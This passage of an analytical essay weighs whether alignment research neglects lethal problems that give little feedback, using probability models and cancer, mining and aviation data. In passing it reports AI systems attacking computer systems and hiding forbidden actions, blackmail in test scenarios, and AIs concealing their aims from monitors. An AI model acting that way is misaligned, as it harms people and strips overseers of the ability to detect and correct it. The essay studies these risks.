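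Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, wrote the review that described much of this supposed streetlighting as correct prioritisation by tractability. LessWrong, where Wentworth published the post, highlighted Kwa's review as one of the more interesting ones in its *voting results for the 2024 review*. Kwa agrees that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy and that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem. But he points out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He thinks it is asking a lot to expect alignment to be different.

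Alice's decision to leave also looks sensible on Kwa's view. If she really had no way to make progress on the problem, several more years of work would have produced nothing, however lethal the problem was.

Still, tractability is a good guide only if importance is also taken into account. A problem that is ten times as tractable as another but only a hundredth as important is a worse use of effort. Kwa's defence works if researchers already weigh importance, or if the tractable problems are about as important as the rest. In Wentworth's model, nobody checks whether they are. So Kwa and Wentworth mainly disagree about how much Bob's results matter, which we can't determine by counting them.

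### Two interpretability teams change course

Recent decisions by two interpretability teams don't fit a model in which only visible progress counts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer AI models. It would work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choose the ones its members were best suited to, and measure progress by empirical feedback.

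Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies how models think at other levels of description.

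Part of the reason is tractability, since methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. These methods are also needed because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

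Current models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who rely on reading what a model writes may therefore miss more of its faults.

These are the teams' own explanations, and organisations rarely announce that they chose a project because it was easy. We also can't tell from these explanations whether a problem that is urgent enough can make up for slow progress. If it can, selection would probably create a negative correlation between urgency and speed of progress among the chosen problems.

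Anthropic's time limit clearly favours problems that give fast feedback. A problem that will appear only in much more capable systems may not qualify, however lethal it is. But the team's new priorities include looking for misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words. One reason Lindsey gives for working on this now is that the easiest check, reading what the model writes, is becoming less useful.

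## Why might the lethal problems be the ones that give no feedback?

A lack of feedback could itself make a problem more dangerous, however researchers choose their problems. People repair the faults they notice, so a fault that nobody notices is more likely to last until it does serious harm.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if the feedback loop engineers rely on in most technical fields can handle AI alignment, people will probably survive. If AI does kill everyone, the loop has probably failed. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly work on futures in which the loop fails.

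### How much of the danger comes from failed loops?

Suppose the loop has an 80% chance of working, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it fails. Out of 1,000 futures, the loop works in 800, and 8 of those end in catastrophe. It fails in the other 200, and 100 of those do. So 100 of the 108 catastrophes, or about 93%, follow a failed loop, even though the loop fails in only a fifth of futures.

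This is Bayes' rule:

P(loop failed | catastrophe) = P(loop failed) × P(catastrophe | loop failed) / P(catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.108 = 0.93

In this example, the odds that the loop fails start at 1 to 4. A catastrophe is 50 times as likely if the loop fails as if it works, so learning that a catastrophe has happened raises the odds of failure to 50 to 4, or 12.5 to 1.

| Chance that the loop works | Catastrophe if it works | Catastrophe if it fails | Overall risk | Share of catastrophes from failed loops |
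|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 50% | 10.8% | 93% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 18% | 56% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 56% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Failed loops account for most catastrophes only if the risk when a loop fails, divided by the risk when it works, is greater than the odds that it works. Those odds are 4 to 1 if the loop works 80% of the time. If it works 99% of the time, they are 99 to 1, so even a fiftyfold difference in risk isn't enough.

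A lot depends on the 1%. A visible fault can still cause a catastrophe if a company releases the system anyway, and people can do terrible things with an AI that works exactly as its makers intended. If these dangers raise the risk to 10% where the loop works, nearly half of all catastrophes happen there.

Wentworth has written that relying on the loop will fail to align human-level or more capable AI with probability close to 1. For someone that pessimistic, the calculation changes little. If the loop fails in 99% of futures, its failure accounts for 99.98% of catastrophes. The argument matters more to optimists, who may expect the loop to work but still have to accept that most of the danger lies in the futures where it doesn't.

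The link between failed loops and catastrophe is one of the inputs, and it holds across all the futures, including those that end well. Selection doesn't create it, so none of this involves Berkson's paradox. In the last row of the table, where the two risks are equal, there is no link, so failed loops are exactly as common among catastrophes as among all futures.

The two risks in the calculation are the risks that remain after any repair. Suppose every future contains one fault that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody repairs it. Where the loop works, people repair the fault 98% of the time, so the remaining risk is 0.02 × 50% = 1%. Where the loop fails, nobody repairs it, and the remaining risk is 50%. The fault is equally lethal in both cases, but 93% of catastrophes still come from failed loops. Wentworth's argument therefore doesn't depend on unseen problems being more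 lethal than visible ones.

### Late, missing and false feedback

The loop can fail in several ways, and only some of them involve a problem that gives no feedback. Wentworth mentions two well-known possibilities. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that its makers have no time for a second attempt, or it might behave well to deceive them. But he spends most of the essay on simpler failures.

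Feedback can come too late. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took decades to show, and no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed it. Feedback can also be missing because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as advertised, but nobody asks whether it could be turned into a bomb, and somebody later discovers that this is easy to do.

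Feedback can also be quick but wrong. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers' experience doesn't. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same flaw. It fixes some faults, but it also rewards the model for faults that the raters overlook.

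A research team in the executive's position would think its problem was unusually tractable. This is a difficulty for the slogan about tractable and lethal problems, because some of the dangerous ones could give fast but misleading feedback.

The essay quotes Paul Christiano on a related limit of trial and error. We can use it to learn which arguments will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because we can see how he votes, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Wentworth thinks alignment is mostly like the second problem, since a large part of it is working out what people want.

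### What is left after years of repair

Repair can also create a correlation between feedback and lethality among the problems that are still open. Suppose that people put effort into a problem in proportion to its severity (how lethal it is, on some numerical scale), and that feedback determines how much of that effort turns into a solution. The rate at which they solve a problem is then feedback × severity. In each short interval, they have a small chance of solving it, and multiplying the chances of failure over many intervals gives:

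P(still open after time t) = exp(−t × feedback × severity)

Suppose a field has 400 problems, with 100 in each combination of severe or mild and fast or slow feedback. Fast feedback has a score of 0.5 and slow feedback 0.1, while severe problems have a severity of 4 and mild ones 1. On average, a severe problem takes half a year to solve with fast feedback and two and a half years with slow feedback. A mild problem with slow feedback takes ten years.

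| Years of work | Fast, severe | Fast, mild | Slow, severe | Slow, mild | Slow share of open severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 14 | 61 | 67 | 90 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 37 | 45 | 82 | 96% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 61 | Nearly 100% |

At the start, half of the fast problems and half of the slow ones are severe. After two years, about 5% of the fast problems still open are severe, compared with 35% of the slow ones, and the odds ratio between speed and severity has fallen from 1 to 0.09. The logarithm of a problem's chance of staying open contains only an interaction between speed and severity. By the log-additive theorem of Gkatzionis and colleagues, that interaction shifts the odds ratio.

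The odds ratio continues to fall, but the correlation coefficient strengthens from −0.24 after one year to −0.29 after two, then weakens to −0.15 after five, because by then few fast problems are left to compare with the slow ones.

Someone who wants to know what danger remains after two years can take this correlation at face value. Only open problems can still cause harm, so they are the whole relevant population for this question, and nearly all the severe problems on the list are slow.

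The list would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about lethality before repair, because slow problems in the model started out no more lethal than fast ones. Looking at the solved problems would not correct the mistake, because speed and severity are negatively correlated there too. After two years, 61% of the solved fast problems were severe, compared with 75% of the solved slow ones, since a slow problem seldom gets solved unless it is severe enough to attract a lot of work. Only the full set of 400 shows that speed and severity were unrelated at the start.

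Repair also makes the open problems milder on average. After two years, 28% of them are severe, down from 50% at the start. The field has solved most of the severe problems, and nearly all the severe ones that remain are slow.

### How much depends on the repair rule?

The correlation between feedback and severity depends on people solving problems at a rate proportional to feedback × severity. If the rate were feedback + severity instead, the chance of a problem staying open would be exp(−t × feedback) × exp(−t × severity). Severe problems would then be equally common among open problems with fast feedback and those with slow feedback.

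If severity had no effect and the rate were equal to the feedback score, severity and feedback would again be uncorrelated. But after two years, 82 of the 100 severe slow problems would still be open, compared with 37 of the severe fast ones. Most of the remaining danger would therefore come from slow problems, even though they were no more likely to be severe than fast ones. To reach that result, the critics need to assume only that feedback speeds up repair.

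Severity might instead put people off, as Yudkowsky suspects. If the rate were feedback divided by severity, then after two years 68% of the open fast problems would be severe, compared with 54% of the open slow ones, which is the opposite of the correlation the slogan describes. This is also the situation that should worry people most, because 173 of the 200 severe problems would still be open, compared with 47 under the original rule.

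The model also assumes that any problem that looks solved has been solved. Suppose a tenth of the apparent solutions only hide the fault, as with the executive's dashboard. Under the original rule, 12 severe fast problems would then remain after two years instead of 2, and 10 of those would be invisible. Slow problems would make up 81% of the remaining severe problems, down from 96%.

Finally, the repair work may shorten the time available. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, because leaders will release powerful AI sooner once the problems they can see look solved. If extra work on the fast problems brought the release forward from two years to one, 67 severe slow problems would still be open at release instead of 45. Dai thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good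 as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution.

The argument reverses if leaders pay no attention to open problems. The release date would then be fixed, so solving a legible problem would simply remove a danger. A commenter on Dai's post described a possible world in which leaders ignore open problems and legible problems also tend to be the important ones. Following Dai's advice there would take researchers away from urgent work.

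### Does it follow that researchers should work without feedback?

Effort doesn't necessarily do the most good where most of the danger lies. In the first example, the overall risk is 10.8%, of which 10 percentage points come from futures where the loop fails and 0.8 from futures where it works. If a team could reduce the risk by a fifth in the futures where the loop works, the overall risk would fall by 0.16 percentage points. To achieve the same drop in the futures where the loop fails, the team would need to reduce the risk there by only 1.6%.

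That is a low bar, but a team with no way to test its ideas might not meet it. Technical progress usually comes from iteration, which is a reason to expect less from research that can't iterate. In this example, visible problems are the better choice if work on them is more than 12.5 times as effective at reducing the risk it addresses. Wentworth's character Alice, who left her problem because she was making no progress, may have faced a much larger difference.

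Researchers can also try to make the loop more likely to work. Raising the chance from 80% to 82% would reduce the overall risk by 0.98 percentage points, more than they would gain by preventing every catastrophe in the futures where the loop already works.

Wentworth accepts this approach. In a discussion of the essay, he wrote that interpretability is valuable mainly because it makes hidden things visible enough to iterate on. He was replying to a reader who had pointed out that people can often restate a problem so that it gives more feedback. Researchers had done this with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up on, by setting it up so that they could test toy solutions and look for counterexamples.

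In the repair model, raising the feedback score of a severe problem from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces its chance of being open after two years from 45% to 2%. But the new version of the problem has to test the same fault. If it only tests something similar, researchers can't use the results to tell whether they have fixed the original fault.

### Would visible problems get fixed anyway?

Another reason Wentworth gives for leaving visible problems alone is that he thinks ordinary business will take care of them. Customers complain, engineers record bugs, and companies hire testers and train away whatever the testers find. If that is enough to make AI safe, alignment researchers who work on RLHF add nothing, and if it isn't, he doubts a little more of the same will help.

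One critic replied that this treats the loop as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees. Techniques such as RLHF fix some faults and hide others, so research on them could make the loop work well enough in some futures where it would otherwise narrowly fail. Wentworth answered that such futures are too rare to matter, because we are unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin.

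An invented scale shows what they disagree about. Suppose the difficulty of alignment is between 0 and 100, ordinary business can handle anything up to 50, and extra research would raise that limit to 55. If every difficulty is equally likely, the research saves 5% of futures. If there is only a 2% chance that the difficulty is between 40 and 60, spread evenly over that range, the research saves 0.5%. Nobody knows the true distribution. The critic added that work might still make the most difference in the close cases, even if they are only a small share of futures.

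It is also unclear how much companies would fix in the ordinary course of business. Leike's colleagues trained away blackmail that had appeared in invented test scenarios, and customers were unlikely to encounter it and complain. The feedback loop worked partly because somebody looked for a fault that wasn't yet bad for business.

Christiano also expects less of companies than Wentworth does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He agrees with the critics that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable. He also expects that some of the most general questions will need unusually careful reasoning because people won't be able to answer them from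 experience in time.

### One critical try and many earlier ones

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. But he rejects Yudkowsky's further claim that they can't learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and open theoretical questions. Nothing forces people to solve the problem by a deadline, which he thinks makes it vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

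Suppose ten independent faults each have a 20% chance of ruining the critical try. If nobody repairs any, the chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If earlier experiments lead researchers to repair eight, it rises to 0.8², or 64%. The experiments make success about six times as likely, even though there is still only one critical try. But if the last two faults can't appear until the critical try, further experiments can't raise the chance above 64%.

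Deception could be a lethal problem that gives no feedback, because an AI that successfully hides its aims also hides whatever else is wrong with it. Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the other hidden faults no longer matter, because people have already lost. If they solve it, they can see the other faults and work on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the opposite view in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They compare testing a weak AI to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted to rule the country. The townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it really could take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable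 than the one they are worried about.

They also imagine that aliens will give humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have a great many successful predictions to support them, but the laws break down near the speed of light. One of the few warnings would be a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

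This example leaves more room for learning than it might seem to, because the warning was there before the launch and people who took it seriously could have held back. It still shows that many successful tests give little protection if the test conditions all differ from the critical ones in a way that matters. Whether they do is a separate question, as one critic of the argument has noted, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

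### Careful iteration under good conditions

Harms (October 2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, looks for a middle position by imagining iteration under unusually good conditions. A project has built Yunna, an AI whose thousands of copies work together like a team of very clever people. Yunna is roughly corrigible, meaning it mostly accepts and supports human correction. It thinks in readable language, and interpretability researchers and security experts watch it constantly. Harms asks whether such a project could gradually make Yunna fully corrigible.

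Harms and Wentworth both think trying this would be reckless and would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail. Harms reduces Wentworth's reasons for failure to three and roughly estimates the chance that each would be fatal: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is or how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

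Harms presents this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are independent. With the same three estimates, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the failures tended to occur in the same futures, or as low as zero if they tended to occur in different ones.

In the discussion under Harms's essay, Wentworth objected that training can reward Yunna for reports that sound as if it had honestly searched its own mind, but can't reward the search itself. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation may have cheated or learned a trick, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

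Wentworth thinks this kind of reasoning mostly fails in practice. He argues that when people can't observe what they care about and measure something else instead, they usually misunderstand how the two are connected, so the measurement is as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. If he is right, passing more tests shouldn't make anyone more confident. That seems too strong as a general rule, since teachers do learn from tests which students understand algebra. It is more plausible for an AI that knows what its testers hope to see.

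Relying on theory instead of experiments wouldn't remove this difficulty, because theoretical plans also have to generalise to a world where critical feedback is missing, as the essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (March 2026) points out. The essay proposes taking much smaller steps and learning how to iterate on the full problem.

A recent industry proposal would also keep the steps small. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

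Smaller steps would give people more chances to notice a fault while they could still correct it, and a pause before each step would give slow feedback time to arrive. In the repair model, a severe slow problem has a 67% chance of still being open after a one-year pause and a 14% chance after a five-year pause. A problem with a feedback score of zero stays open however long the pause lasts.

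## Where both have been measured, does fast feedback go with less deadly problems?

If researchers choose problems by feedback alone, claim B (studied problems are less lethal than unstudied ones) is true only if fast-feedback problems were less lethal to begin with. Nobody has measured that link for alignment, but three other fields have data on something close to it.

| Field | What stands for feedback | What stands for lethality | What the data compare |
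|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | How soon a trial can give an answer | Share of patients who die within five years | Types and stages of cancer |
| Workplace safety | Frequent minor injuries and near misses | Deaths at work | Kinds of accident, and workplaces |
| Air travel | Non-fatal incidents and accidents | A passenger's chance of dying on a flight | Airlines |

Only the cancer data compare problems that researchers can choose between. The data from the other two fields show whether frequent events, which give fast feedback, are correlated with rare, deadly ones.

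### Deadlier cancers give faster answers

To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients live longer with it, so a trial has to continue until enough patients have died. Suppose a trial enrols 1,000 patients on the same day and needs 100 deaths. If patients die at a steady rate h per year, 100 of them will have died after −ln(0.9)/h, or 0.105/h, years. When only 10% of patients survive for five years, h is ln(10)/5, or 0.46, and the wait is less than three months. When 70% survive for five years, h is 0.071 and the wait is about 18 months.

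Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011. One tested a drug for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body and which about 20% of patients survive for five years. That trial took three years, with a median follow-up of 12.8 months, and found a gain of 3.9 months of life. The other tested a treatment for localised cancer, which about 80% of patients survive for five years. It took 18 years, with a median follow-up of 9.1 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

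To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues matched a national registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage.

| Stage | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back after treatment) | Poor | 17,679 |
| Metastatic | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
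| In situ (has not invaded nearby tissue) | Excellent | 152 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | 523 |

The paper's text reports fewer than 500 prevention trials, while its chart shows 523. Either way, there were more than 20 metastatic cancer trials for every prevention trial.

Claim B is false for metastatic, regional and localised cancer. The deadlier stages give faster feedback, so a field that prefers quick answers ends up working on deadlier cancers. If researchers had divided their trials equally among the three stages, patients in the average trial would have had a 57% chance of dying within five years. With the actual numbers of trials, the figure is 63%.

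These survival rates include the benefits of treatment, so they are closer to measuring the risk that remains after treatment than how deadly each cancer is without it. Treatment is unlikely to explain the result, because successful research should raise survival in the most-studied cancers and so weaken the pattern. Budish and colleagues also found much the same pattern using survival rates from 1973, before most of the trials.

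A critic could fairly object to measuring lethality by stage. A drug that prevented lung cancer would avert the same deaths that a drug for late-stage lung cancer can only delay, but it would take far longer to test. Avastin, a drug for late-stage lung cancer, extended median survival from 10.3 to 12.3 months. As of 2015, US regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. If lethality includes all the deaths that a solution could avert, some of the problems with the slowest feedback in cancer research are also among the most lethal.

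### What happens when the answer comes sooner

Researchers might neglect early cancers because the science is harder or because patients with a good chance of survival want new drugs less, rather than because feedback is slow. Budish and colleagues tested this with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for survival. In leukaemia and other blood cancers, doctors can use blood counts and bone marrow samples to see whether a treatment is working, and regulators accept these results as evidence. Surrogates supported 92% of drug approvals for blood cancers in their data, compared with 53% for other cancers.

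Each extra ten percentage points of survival goes with about 12% more trials among blood cancers, but about 11% fewer among other cancers. This is evidence against the idea that early cancers get fewer trials simply because they are less promising, since blood cancers with high survival rates should then get few trials too. The two groups have similar numbers of trials when survival is very low and trials would be quick anyway, so blood cancers don't seem to be more attractive in general. They could still differ from other cancers in some way that matters more at high survival rates, but the simplest explanation is that quick answers attract research.

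Private funders respond to speed more strongly. Each extra ten percentage points of survival goes with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Companies usually file their patents before trials begin, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so a long trial uses up much of the time they have to profit from a drug. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, all were publicly funded except six with implausible dates. About half of the trials in the registry have no recorded sponsor, so the overall split between public and private funding is uncertain.

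Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life were lost because of the long waits. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, except where survival had been very low at the start. If the other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In these data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certain survival corresponds to 8.1 extra years of life, so the average gain would have been 8.1 × 0.132 = 1.07 years per patient. Across everyone in the United States diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years.

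The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million years, and the estimate assumes that faster trials would have helped other cancers as much as they seem to have helped blood cancers. It also measures the harm from slow answers rather than from bad choices, since even a perfectly far-sighted funder would prefer a quick trial to a slow one. Still, a field can lose many lives by neglecting slow problems even when they are less deadly, so critics of alignment research could be right about the harm from neglect and still be wrong about claim B.

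Cancer is a poor model for a catastrophe that has never happened, because cancer deaths provide feedback. Doctors trust blood counts in leukaemia because they have seen that patients whose counts improve tend to live longer. A surrogate measure can mislead when its link to survival is uncertain. The level of a protein called PSA rises with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not extend anyone's life. Nobody could check a surrogate for human extinction against the real outcome.

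### Heinrich's triangle

Workplace accidents seem to show the opposite link. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. At those ratios, a factory with one major injury every ten years would have a minor injury about every four months and a harmless accident about every 12 days. A manager who wanted fast feedback would study the harmless accidents.

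Claim B would be true of that manager's choices, partly because people don't tolerate accidents that are both common and deadly. Similarly, in the repair model, repair removes the severe fast-feedback problems first. Heinrich thought the manager would still be doing the right thing, because he believed minor and major accidents have the same causes. If so, fixing whatever led to the 300 harmless incidents would also prevent the major injury.

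Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, looked for this connection in 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 by testing whether each additional incident at a mine raised the odds of a death there the following year. The last column of the table adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Number | Odds ratio for a death next year | After adjustment |
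|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable incident without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more incidents of every kind and more deaths, so before adjustment every kind of incident predicts deaths. Mines where someone died in the following year had about ten times as many injuries with lost workdays as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. After adjustment, the two most common kinds of injury no longer predict deaths, while disabling injuries still do and incidents without injury do slightly.

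Adjusting for hours worked may remove too much, since longer hours expose miners to both minor and fatal accidents. How one measures severity also matters. Yorio and Moore added up the workdays lost or restricted because of injuries at each mine. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year compared with mines that had none, even after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with 1 to 16 such days had no higher odds than mines with none. They tried several groupings before choosing these, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

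The numbers also don't fit the triangle, in which incidents without injury should be the most common. Mines reported more than four times as many injuries with lost workdays as incidents without injury. They have to report only certain incidents that hurt nobody, such as fires and roof falls, so most near misses never enter the data.

A mine's record can warn of a death even if the accidents in it and the death have different immediate causes, for instance if careless management leads to both cut fingers and collapsing roofs. The evidence is mixed on whether accidents of different severity have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite Saloniemi and Oksanen, who found that they don't, and Wright and van der Schaaf, who found that they do. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview about the mine study, the US institute for workplace safety left the question to future research.

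If minor injuries and deaths had the same causes, they should also fall together. Krause points out in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* that US injury rates fell steadily over about ten years while the rate of deaths at work stayed almost level. This is evidence against a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths, but some of the fall in injuries could reflect changes in what employers recorded.

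Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. TRIR is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. The researchers found no association between TRIR and deaths, and concluded that the two have different causes.

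That conclusion goes further than their data allow. Hallowell and colleagues also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours could have a true rate of anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries over that many hours. A measure this noisy might fail to predict deaths even if minor and fatal accidents had identical causes. The study is stronger evidence that managers can't use injury rates to judge the risk of a death than it is that minor and fatal accidents are unrelated.

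For someone worried about an unprecedented catastrophe, the disabling injuries may be the most useful part of the mine data. They were the events closest to a death and the clearest warning of one, but they were rare and so gave the slowest feedback. There were 1,613 over 13 years across 27,446 mines, so most mines never had one. Even so, mines had enough deaths for researchers to check which warnings predicted them.

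### Airlines with more incidents

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang asked whether passengers face a higher risk on airlines that have more non-fatal incidents. They measured risk as the chance that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it. If four flights out of 10 million have fatal crashes, and those crashes kill 60% of the passengers on average, the risk is 4 × 0.6 / 10 million, or about 1 in 4.2 million.

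They compared this risk with the rate of non-fatal events at major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly *lower* death risks, and the correlation became more negative as the events became more severe. In *Up Where We Belong?*, an earlier talk with the same figures, Barnett (1997) remarked that leaving out the minor events made the record of non-fatal events a worse indicator of death risk.

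Preferring an airline because it has more accidents would be a mistake. Barnett and Wang report no significance test for these correlations, and there were few major airlines to compare. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to pass the usual significance test.

Differences in death risk between the airlines are also mostly luck. The long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. USAir accounted for more than half of their combined death toll, with each accident weighted by the share of passengers killed. If all these airlines had been equally safe, there was still an 11% chance that one of them would have accounted for that much of the toll. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. Incidents could not correlate strongly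 with such an unstable measure, even if they were a sign of danger.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how accidents are counted, because a serious accident in which a passenger dies moves from the non-fatal count to the fatal one. This affects serious accidents most, because there are fewer of them, and they also have the most negative correlation.

Incident counts also failed to track death risk over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on US domestic flights doubled, while the passenger death risk fell by two-thirds. The extra reports may reflect more careful reporting by airlines rather than more danger. Barnett and Wang still want safety experts to investigate every incident. An investigator can learn why a single engine failed, even if the number of failed engines does not indicate an airline's death risk.

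Air travel has since become safer, which makes deaths an even worse source of feedback. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports Barnett's later estimate of one death per 33.1 million boardings in the safest group of countries from 2008 to 2017. At that rate, an airline with 33 million boardings a year would expect a crash that kills 100 people about once a century.

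Of the three fields, air travel comes closest to the danger that worries alignment researchers, because its worst failures are rare and kill many people at once. But investigators can study the wreckage and recordings from a crash, and the industry can then change its aircraft, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

### Does the harm come all at once?

The link between feedback and lethality therefore differs from field to field. Deadlier cancers give faster feedback, deadlier kinds of workplace accident give slower feedback, and the airline data are too sparse to show a link either way. We could learn nothing about alignment from an average across these fields, but we might learn something from the reasons they differ.

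The speed of feedback depends partly on whether the harm comes in small pieces or all at once. A hazard that kills about 1,000 people every year and one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million both kill 1,000 people a year on average. If a safety measure halves the first hazard, deaths drop to about 500 in the first year, so the benefit is soon clear. If a measure halves the chance of the second, the probability of a century without a disaster rises only from about 90% to 95%. Such a century would be weak evidence that the measure worked, because it is only about 1.05 times as likely with a measure that works as with one that does nothing.

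More deaths mean faster feedback for hazards of the first kind, as in cancer trials, but a larger death toll gives no extra warning of hazards of the second kind. The disaster may be the first clear evidence of those.

Alignment problems could be of either kind. An AI agent that breaks into computer systems does some damage each time, and the more often this happens, the sooner developers learn about it and can test a fix. If the most lethal problems begin with many small failures like these, lethality and fast feedback could go together. But an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it may do no visible harm before then. If most of the lethal problems are like that, the critics are right that fast feedback goes with less deadly problems.

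The critics' case for claim B is therefore stronger for some problems than for others. For Concealment, one of the four invented problems, the danger and the lack of feedback have the same source. The case is less clear for Drift. A system whose aims shift over a decade might make many small, strange decisions along the way, but these would give useful feedback only if someone could recognise them as early signs of the same problem.

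## What can studied problems tell us about unstudied ones?

Alignment research produces facts, such as how often fast-feedback problems are lethal, and methods, such as ways to train a model not to blackmail people. Claim C (what researchers learn on studied problems does not carry over to the rest) is mainly about methods. Facts can fail to carry over for a similar reason, since the data don't cover the kinds of problem that nobody studies. Facts are the simpler case because statisticians have worked out what one can infer from a selected sample.

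### Lethality beyond the studied range

If researchers choose problems by feedback speed alone, the share of lethal problems at each speed is the same among studied problems as in the population. Bareinboim and colleagues define recovering such a population share from selected data only for cases where every combination of traits has some chance of appearing in that data. Epidemiologists call a similar requirement positivity. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a treatment that doctors never prescribe to patients with a certain condition, which it calls a structural violation. A random violation occurs when a combination is possible but happens to be missing from the sample.

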